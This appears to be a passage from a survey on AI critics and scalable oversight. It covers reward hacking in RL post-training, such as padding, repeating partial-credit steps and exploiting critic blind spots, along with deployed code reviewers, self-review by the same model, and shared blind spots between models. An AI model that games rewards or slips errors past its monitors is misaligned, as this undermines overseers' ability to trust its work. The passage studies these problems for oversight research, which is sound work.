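A stronger penalty for irrelevance produced shorter, less complete answers. They were also less accurate, apparently because the policy answered directly and drew less on the source passages. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, the average length rose to 179 and the policy copied large parts of the passages. These scores come from the reward models, but the researchers saw the same pattern in most of the 30 examples they read.

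Policies trained on mathematics can also pad their solutions. When Xie, Shi and colleagues made the penalty for a wrong step too large, the policy learned to write long series of simple, correct steps. The average reward per token rose, but fewer final answers were correct. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 lowered a small Qwen model's score on one set of competition problems from 23.9% to 16.6%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a solution goes in circles without reaching the right answer.

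For factual writing, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives each true claim a reward of 1 and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, true or false. If the penalty is 0.3, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when it has more than a 30% chance of being true. This discourages padding with doubtful claims, but a policy could still gain by adding obvious ones. The formula also gives vague and precise claims the same reward when they are true, even though vague claims are more likely to be true.

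A policy can also improve its reward by making the kinds of errors that the critic misses. Cao and colleagues kept their critic fixed during training and acknowledged that its task gets harder as the policy improves. One result in the translation study may be a sign of this problem. On English-to-German news translations, the policy trained on marked words scored about a point higher on COMET22 than the one trained on xCOMET's sentence score. Yet two professional translators rated the two policies' translations about equally, at 66.9 and 66.8 from one translator and 56.1 and 57.6 from the other.

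COMET22 and xCOMET belong to the same family of metrics and may share weaknesses, so the policy could have learned to score higher on both without translating better. But humans rated only 200 translations, which may have been too few to detect a small improvement. On a newer set with longer texts and a stronger translation model, human raters did prefer the policy trained on marked words, by 2.3 points out of 100, and the gap was larger for longer texts.

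Voting, reliability weights and second-level checks can remove some of a critic's false reports, but they can't recover an error that the critic missed in every reading. An independent check of the result limits the effect of the critic's mistakes. CAPO's weights ensure that every token in a correct solution gets a higher reward than any token in a wrong one, whatever the critic reports, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* gives full credit instead of partial credit when the final answer is right. Research reports and translations have no such check, so a policy trained on them by these methods depends much more on the critic.

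## What deployed code reviewers show

Many programmers now get comments from a language model critic at work every day. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the main code. The critic also reviews the pull request automatically and comments on particular lines. Unlike raters in an experiment, the programmers have their own work to finish and can ignore the comments.

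OpenAI has published the fullest account of a deployed code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer trained as part of the company's Codex coding models. It reviews every pull request inside OpenAI, and in October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day.

### What changed after CriticGPT

CriticGPT read a question and a single block of code. Most automatic code reviewers gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but many bugs depend on code outside the diff. For example, if a change makes a function return a list instead of a number, the diff may look fine while another file that calls the function stops working.

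The Codex reviewer can open any file in the repository and run code to check a suspected problem before reporting it. OpenAI had people judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a standard prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. Trębacz and colleagues designed that training to keep false alarms low, accepting some loss of recall, because they expected programmers to stop using a noisy tool.

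*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a bug that Anthropic's competing product found outside the diff. The product was reviewing changes to the encryption code of TrueNAS, a storage system, when it flagged existing code nearby that silently wiped the stored encryption keys at every synchronization.

### When a comment is worth showing

OpenAI's rule for showing a comment weighs what it could save against what it could waste:

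```
value = P(right) × cost saved
        − cost of checking
        − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm
```

A comment is worth showing if the value is above zero. Here are two comments with invented costs, in minutes of a programmer's time:

| Comment | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Checking | False alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This change can delete customer data | 30% | 240 | 10 | 15 | +51.5 |
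| This variable name is clumsy | 95% | 1 | 2 | 15 | −1.8 |

The reviewer should show the warning about customer data, which is probably wrong, and keep quiet about the name, although it is almost certainly right. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth showing:

```
P(right) > (checking + false alarm) / (saved + false alarm)
```

The data warning is worth posting if its probability of being correct exceeds 25/255, or about 10%. For the variable name, the threshold is 17/16, so even complete certainty wouldn't justify the comment. A correct nitpick can therefore have negative value. OpenAI gives the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

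The rule treats each comment separately, which probably understates the harm from false alarms. A programmer who has just investigated several false alarms may ignore the next comment, even if it is right. The harm also differs between projects, so OpenAI lets teams write instructions that set how much the reviewer reports, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many as possible.

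### A critic for training and a critic for people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic should favour precision when people read its reports, but recall when it checks code during training, even if that makes it over-sensitive. In training, software processes the reports, so false alarms don't waste anyone's time or annoy anyone. A training task can also come with extra details that tell the critic exactly what the code should do, whereas a reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the programmer intended and shouldn't be too sure of its guess.

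They warn that using one critic for both jobs could make it bad at both. A policy trained hard to satisfy the critic might also become overly cautious or write in a stylized way that frustrates users.

The argument about human readers is convincing, but the one about training needs more evidence. OpenAI's post includes no training runs that compare the two kinds of critic. The survey of automatic checkers discussed earlier gives the training argument some support, since wrong passes that a policy could learn to trigger did more harm than random mistakes. But a critic's false alarms may not be random. If it objects to the same sound technique every time, the policy will learn to avoid that technique, so over-sensitivity is probably safest when the false alarms follow no pattern. Text2Grad argues for precision over recall when a critic's marks become rewards for individual words.

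### What programmers did with the comments

OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex, and that more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

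Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about as effective on Codex's code as on code written by people. They looked for a difference because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and could learn to get around its own checks. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer is somewhat less accurate on Codex's code, or that people put less effort into fixing code they didn't write, and the percentages don't show which.

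When an AI agent's pull request gets an AI review, a reviewer is often the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents on GitHub and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. Among those reviewed, Codex was a reviewer on 54.1% of the pull requests it had written, and GitHub's own agent, Copilot, was a reviewer on 95.7% of its own. The study did not examine whether the comments were right.

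An author may act on a comment without confirming that it is correct. Making a harmless edit can be quicker than checking whether the objection is sound, especially when an agent makes the edit. Authors may also ignore comments that identify real bugs. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. This would be better evidence, but OpenAI gives no figures or comparison group, and it sells the product it is evaluating.

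Anthropic also has a stake in the figures it reports for its code review system. The system runs several agents that look for bugs in parallel and verify the findings before posting them. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. After Anthropic introduced the system internally, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

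That 1% is weak evidence of accuracy because it leaves out false alarms that engineers ignore. A spokesperson told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that a finding counts as marked incorrect when an engineer closes the comment without fixing the problem. The rise from 16% to 54% shows that pull requests now get more comments, but some of those comments could be wrong.

### Independent counts from public repositories

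Researchers outside these companies have counted what happens to AI comments in public projects, with very different results. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied an earlier generation of tools, most of them built on OpenAI's models of the time. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by three newer agents in 341 Python projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared people and AI agents across 278,790 review conversations. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted:

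| Study | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later edit dealt with the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | The author adopted the suggested code and kept it in the merged version | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The 54.8% for Codex is close to OpenAI's 52.7%, but the two figures measure different things. On GitHub, a person can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) also distinguishes between an applied edit, a closed discussion and a repaired problem.

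Copilot's higher rate also doesn't make it the better critic, because only 18.1% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 88.6% of Codex's. Copilot's were more often about documentation or a different way of writing the code. Comments that included replacement code succeeded more often than comments without it (75.5% compared with 64.6%), so a company could raise its product's rate by having it suggest easy edits.

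Resolution rates can also understate how many comments programmers accept. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments got any reply, so nobody knows why programmers left most of them open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions that followed. In 114, the programmer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved. In 112, the programmer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was incorrect.

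Zhong and colleagues found a similar mixture among 383 AI suggestions that code authors had answered but not adopted. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases. In another 24.0%, someone had applied a different fix, so the criticism may well have been right. Human suggestions may also have an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because a human reviewer can often block a change until its author responds.

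Among the older tools, those that commented on specific blocks of changed lines did better than those that commented on a whole file (6.5–19.2% compared with 0.9–4.2%). This fits the idea that programmers need to know where the problem is, although the tools also differed in other ways.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the agent-written pull requests that only automatic reviewers had commented on and 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They partly attribute the difference to noisy comments, because keyword counts classed most comments as noise in 60.2% of the abandoned, automatically reviewed requests. But they didn't measure noise in the merged requests, and 36 of the 98 abandoned ones had comments from GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general code critic. People may also have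 left some pull requests to the automatic reviewers because they had no interest in merging them.

### Counting the bugs that reviewers miss

These rates don't count bugs that drew no comment. To measure recall, OpenAI took problems in its own code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to find them again. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the change, it found a large share of the serious problems, and more computation mostly reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues explain that few tokens can be enough because showing that code is wrong may take only one well-chosen check, whereas writing correct code can require a broad search.

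Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex's, where it also fell faster as the budget shrank. The researchers acknowledge that the test covers only known problems and can't measure whether new findings are right. The list of known problems also started from an AI reviewer's reports, so it leaves out bugs that such reviewers tend to miss, and recall on all bugs is probably lower.

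Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, avoided this problem by starting from tests. They took 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a web framework, all of which passed a benchmark's usual tests. Stronger tests and a check of every label identified 55 as wrong. Three Claude models then reviewed each change with the repository available and permission to run code:

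| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

In this study, more effort caught more errors, but even the best setting let through almost half of the wrong changes. Across all settings, the models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews. The bugs were unusually hard to catch because each wrong change had already passed a set of tests. The labels are debatable for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, since the original request may not have required what the failing test checks. Without those 32, the study no longer supports a benefit from more effort. The lead researcher's company makes a code review tool, as do OpenAI and Anthropic.

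*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests models on bugs from the history of real projects. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs, and the other half were discovered only after the change was merged. In its five most important comments, Claude Opus 5 named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered later. The second figure is strong evidence that a model reviewer can find bugs that people miss. The results also suggest that the field studies are dated, because the best model from February 2026 caught 47.7% of all the bugs and Opus 5, from July, caught 71.9%.

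The benchmark's estimate that people and the agent would together catch 82.1% is less certain, because it adds the bugs the agent found to everything human reviewers caught without it. In the earlier trial with ChatGPT's reviews, developers who started from the automatic review commented on fewer lines, so people may catch less when they start from one. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six problems per pull request, and the judges checked only whether one of them matched the known bug.

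Recall was up to 25.5% lower in two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff alone. Larger changes were also harder to review, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's figures. Its reviewer averaged 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those of fewer than 50, so the small changes got at least a third more findings per line. Large changes may contain fewer bugs per line, but the reviewer may also be missing more of the bugs in them.

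Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious bug, and a reviewer catches 64% of those bugs and never comments on sound code. About 94 changes would then get no comments, and 3 or 4 of them would still have a serious bug.

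## Whether critics keep up with stronger models

OpenAI's code reviewer had lower recall on code written by Codex than on code written by people. As policies improve, the errors they still make will probably be harder to find, and a critic that works well today could miss them. But there is a theoretical reason to hope that critics can keep up.

### Why criticism might be the easier task

A single flaw is enough to show that an answer is not fully correct. A program, for example, has to work on every input, so a critic can show that it is broken by finding one input on which it fails. A rater can then confirm the failure by running the program on that input.

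Saunders and colleagues compare this with the distinction between the classes P and NP in complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computation they need. A computer can quickly solve problems in P. For problems in NP, it can quickly check a proposed solution, but finding one may take far longer. For example, factoring a huge number is hard, but checking proposed factors only requires multiplying them.

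By this analogy, a policy that imitates people can learn to solve only problems that people can solve. RLHF extends this to problems whose answers people can check. A critic extends it further, to problems where raters can recognize a valid objection to an answer even if they can't check the whole answer. For example, if a critic finds an input that makes a program fail, a rater can confirm the bug by running the program on that input, even though nobody could test every possible input.

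Some objections are hard to judge, so the proposed solution is to train a second critic that looks for faults in critiques. Suppose the first critic flags a program for losing data when two users save at once. The second critic identifies a lock that prevents this, and the rater only has to read the line with the lock. In theory, each additional critic extends the range of problems that people can supervise. DeepSeek's second-level check of its proof checker uses a similar approach.

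But the argument shows only that the rater's job is easy. The critic still has to find the flaw, and the failing input may be one in a billion. The theory assumes a critic that never misses a valid objection, so any answer it doesn't object to must be correct. A real critic may report nothing because it missed the flaw.

### Flaws that are hard to criticize

A critic can report an omission only if it has information about what is missing. The critics in the 2022 study were given the source passage, and most of their critiques concerned missing content. A critic that reads a research report has no such passage. If the report omits an important study, the critic must already have information about the study or search for it, which can require redoing much of the research.

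Other errors depend on knowledge that neither the critic nor the rater has. Saunders and colleagues give the example of judging a plan to deal with climate change. This may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change, so breaking the problem down never produces an easy question.

Some judgements are also hard to put into words. People can easily tell a cat from a dog but may struggle to explain why a particular photo doesn't show a dog. And if the critic and the policy learned the same mistake in training, the critic won't flag it.

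### Three ways to keep pace

Suppose a developer trains a better policy and a better critic, and then measures what share of each policy's errors each critic finds. The figures are made up:

| | Old policy's errors | New policy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old critic | 50% | 30% |
| New critic | 80% | 60% |

Recall on a fixed set of errors, those made by the old policy, has risen from 50% with the old critic to 80% with the new one. But the developer will use the new critic on the new policy, where its recall is 60%, so the more important comparison is between 50% and 60%. The critic has kept pace with the policy. If its recall on the new policy's errors were 40%, it would have fallen behind despite its progress on the fixed set.

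Neither comparison shows whether raters benefit as much as before. The benefit also depends on how raters handle false reports, which make up a growing share of a critic's comments as real errors get rarer.

Much of the evidence of progress comes from fixed test sets. CriticGPT's 30-fold saving in compute was estimated on planted bugs, and the recent jump in recall among code reviewers was measured on bugs from the history of real projects.

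### Self-critique in 2022

In an early comparison of how well models critique their own errors, Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing ability to both write and critique summaries. Raters found nothing to criticize in under 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the strongest model's. Even when raters had found a flaw, summaries by stronger models were harder to critique. Yet the stronger models more often wrote a helpful critique of their own flawed summaries, so they got better at criticizing faster than their errors got harder to find.

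This measure does not capture recall, because a critique counted as helpful if a rater judged that it pointed out a real shortcoming, even if it missed others. Raters also decided which summaries were flawed, and unaided raters in the same project missed most of the flaws that writers had deliberately hidden. The trend may therefore not hold for errors too subtle for raters to notice. The training data also contained more critiques of stronger models' summaries, though the researchers thought this made little difference.

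The researchers ran the same comparison on four small tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, where software could check both the answers and the critiques. The trends were similar but less consistent, and they saw no strong reason to think improvement with scale was a general rule.

They also didn't know whether the trend would hold if both the policy and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning, since their models had learned only by imitating people. The doubt is reasonable because a policy trained on ratings gets more reward when raters miss its errors, so its remaining errors may become harder to find than an imitating model's. Reinforcement learning can also improve the critic, as it did for CriticGPT, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. OpenAI's later comparison of critics of different sizes doesn't settle this, because it used planted bugs.

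### Flaws that models detect but do not state

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating answers, discriminating good answers from bad ones, and critiquing them. They called the differences generator-discriminator-critique gaps. To put the abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to the same question and compared three ways of choosing one:

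- **Generation:** take either answer at random.
- **Discrimination:** have the model estimate how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and take the one with the lower estimate.
- **Critique:** have the model criticize each answer and a person judge how valid and serious each critique is, then take the answer with the less damaging one.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Of its pairs of answers, 36% will have two correct answers, 16% two wrong ones, and 48% one of each. Only the mixed pairs give the method of choosing a chance to matter. With made-up success rates, the results would be:

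| Method | Correct choice in mixed pairs | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (random choice) | 50% | 60% |
| Critique | 60% | 65% |
| Discrimination | 75% | 72% |
| Perfect choice | 100% | 84% |

The gap between critique and discrimination is 7 points. By this measure, the model can detect more flaws than it can explain to a person. Comparing answers to the same question prevents a model from scoring well just by recognizing which questions are hard.

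For summaries, discrimination beat critique by about the same margin at every level of model ability. Showing people eight critiques per answer narrowed the gap but didn't seem to eliminate it. Results on the small tasks were mixed. Critique beat discrimination at addition and reading comprehension, probably because software checked the critiques, so the model could try objections it wasn't sure of.

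A positive gap doesn't prove that the model had a specific objection it failed to state. The researchers point out that the model could have recognized a labeller's writing style and learned that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. That knowledge would help it choose between answers but give a rater nothing to check.

The gap still matters for training, because a rater who relies on critiques can't penalize a flaw that no critique mentions. Removing the rater didn't help in a related test, where the model had to pick an honest summary over a deliberately misleading one. However many critiques the model wrote, choosing by its own rating of the best one was less accurate than choosing by its direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw, though the rating may have favoured nitpicks.

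Saunders and colleagues also give a reason to prefer critiques to direct estimates. If programmers don't know about a common type of security hole, a model trained on their labels will learn to call code with that hole safe. A critic could describe the hole, and a programmer could then confirm that it exists.

### Varying the critic and the policy separately

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models in every pairing, with one answering questions and the other judging whether each answer was correct. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three areas, nearly every judge tended to miss a larger share of the wrong answers written by stronger models.

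This seems to be because weaker models contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while stronger ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. But this selection would include any problem whose official answer is wrong, so some of the stronger model's "errors" might be correct answers. The two Qwen models may also share mistakes, though this can't explain why judges from other families showed the same pattern.

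On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% as judges got stronger, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other two areas, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones on hard problems.

This may be partly because the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. When they rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of their written checks contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that works this way gains little from the principle that checking is easier than solving.

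As a result, checking raised accuracy more for weaker policies. On one group of mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than the 27B version's. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it marked wrong, the difference was 2.5 points.

These results don't contradict the 2022 finding. The fall from 68% to 17% occurred when the policy improved and the judge stayed the same, whereas Saunders and colleagues improved both together. The models are also old, and they gave only verdicts. More recently, GPT-5 rejected nearly all the flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify*, including some it had written, but was less reliable at locating the first error. Strong critics may therefore keep up better at detecting errors than at locating them.

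### Mistakes that models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Their measure builds on an older one called error consistency:

```
consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Here, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 10% of the time. If they instead agree on 91%, the consistency is 0.5, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 55% of the time. The second pair could be much worse at catching each other's errors, even with the same benchmark scores as the first.

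When two models give different wrong answers, one might still object to the other's. Goel and colleagues therefore counted different wrong answers as disagreement and also accounted for the probability each model gave to each option. They compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests, grouping them by accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

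They also had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

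This makes shared blind spots a concern for critics, but the evidence is indirect. The similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the study shows a correlation but doesn't establish its cause. The judges also gave verdicts without looking for specific errors, and such a search might have revealed some of the mistakes they shared. Using a critic from another developer should still help, since even leading models often failed on different Lean-labelled proofs. But combining verdicts can't be relied on to correct errors that every model makes.

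### A weak critic for a stronger policy

If critics fall behind, they might still be useful to a stronger policy. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes that a weak model only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case, and the strong model can work out the rest. The weak model doesn't need to solve the problem or judge the answer.

The researchers first tested this without any training. A strong model answered, a weaker one critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, took GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. Qwen3-8B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, took 60 AIME competition problems. With 16 attempts, a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded:

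| Test | Attempts | Strong model alone | With weak critiques | With a harmful critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.5% | 52.0% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 16 | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | 1 | 61.6% | 72.1% | – |
| IFEval | 16 | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| AIME | 1 | 71.7% | 75.0% | – |
| AIME | 16 | 86.7% | 90.0% | – |

For the last column, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused it for all 16 attempts. On IFEval, even these critiques gave much better results than no revision, so most of the gain there probably came from the second attempt. The researchers could have confirmed this by testing revision without a critique, but they didn't. The AIME gains amount to two problems out of 60. The GPQA Diamond results with 16 attempts are better evidence that a critique's content matters, because harmful critiques removed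 the whole gain.

The researchers then trained strong models to do as well without the critique as with it, much as Cursor did with its hints:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model critiques each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
3. The software keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
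4. For each token of the original answer, the strong model computes its probabilities with the critique in view. Training then moves its probabilities without the critique toward these.
5. The improved model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For example, if the critique lowers the model's probability of a wrong number from 0.7 to 0.3, training pushes that probability toward 0.3 even when the model is given no critique.

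Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on 129 GPQA science questions and tested it on 121 others. Its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The peak probably overstates the gain, because the researchers picked it using the same 121 questions.

The main weakness is the filter in step 3. The method is meant for tasks where reliable labels may not exist, but the filter depends on checking whether each revised answer is correct. A developer who can check that could skip the critic and reward the policy directly for correct answers. The filter therefore requires much of the supervision that the weak critic is supposed to replace. It can also keep a critique that made no difference, because the original answer doesn't have to be wrong.

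Critiques might still add information to those labels, for instance by indicating which tokens to change. But the paper reports no training run with the same labels and no critiques, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the critiques. A better test would filter critiques using only what the weak model can judge. The experiment without training avoided the problem because it used the correct answers only for scoring.

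### Judging research proposals

Open-ended work often has no correct answer to compare with. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed clearly and the researchers were confident.

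Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Chance could explain almost every model's score.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those were part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues suspect that in such pairs models focus too much on how closely a proposal answers the question. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web.

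The test is only loosely related to criticism, because the model has to choose between proposals rather than locate a flaw. A critic could find a real flaw in each proposal and still choose the wrong one, because choosing requires weighing the flaws against each other. A model could also choose correctly without finding any specific flaw.

Models do much better when research gives them measurable feedback. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the computing time, though the margin is uncertain. The model in *TasteVal* could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while the models in *TASTE* had only the text of the proposals and were scored against researchers' opinions. These differences could explain why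 models now seem better at doing research than at judging proposals for it, the reverse of what the theory that checking is easier than doing predicts.

### Whether raters still benefit

The trials with raters don't show how a critic's benefit changes as policies improve, because none of them compared policies of different strength. In Saunders and colleagues' main trial, the strongest model wrote all the critiques. In the study of research reports, the fact-checking agents got stronger from round to round, but the reports stayed the same and the specialists had more chances to reconsider.

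An informative trial would have raters judge answers from a weaker and a stronger policy, both without a critic and with the best critic available at the time of each policy. The developer would then compare how much the critic improved the raters' accuracy for each policy. It would be hard to know which judgements are right, because people are most likely to miss the stronger policy's errors.

Raters may benefit from better critics. When Saunders and colleagues asked raters to choose between two summaries, critiques written by people significantly improved the raters' accuracy, measured against the combined judgement of five other raters. Critiques written by the model improved it only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.
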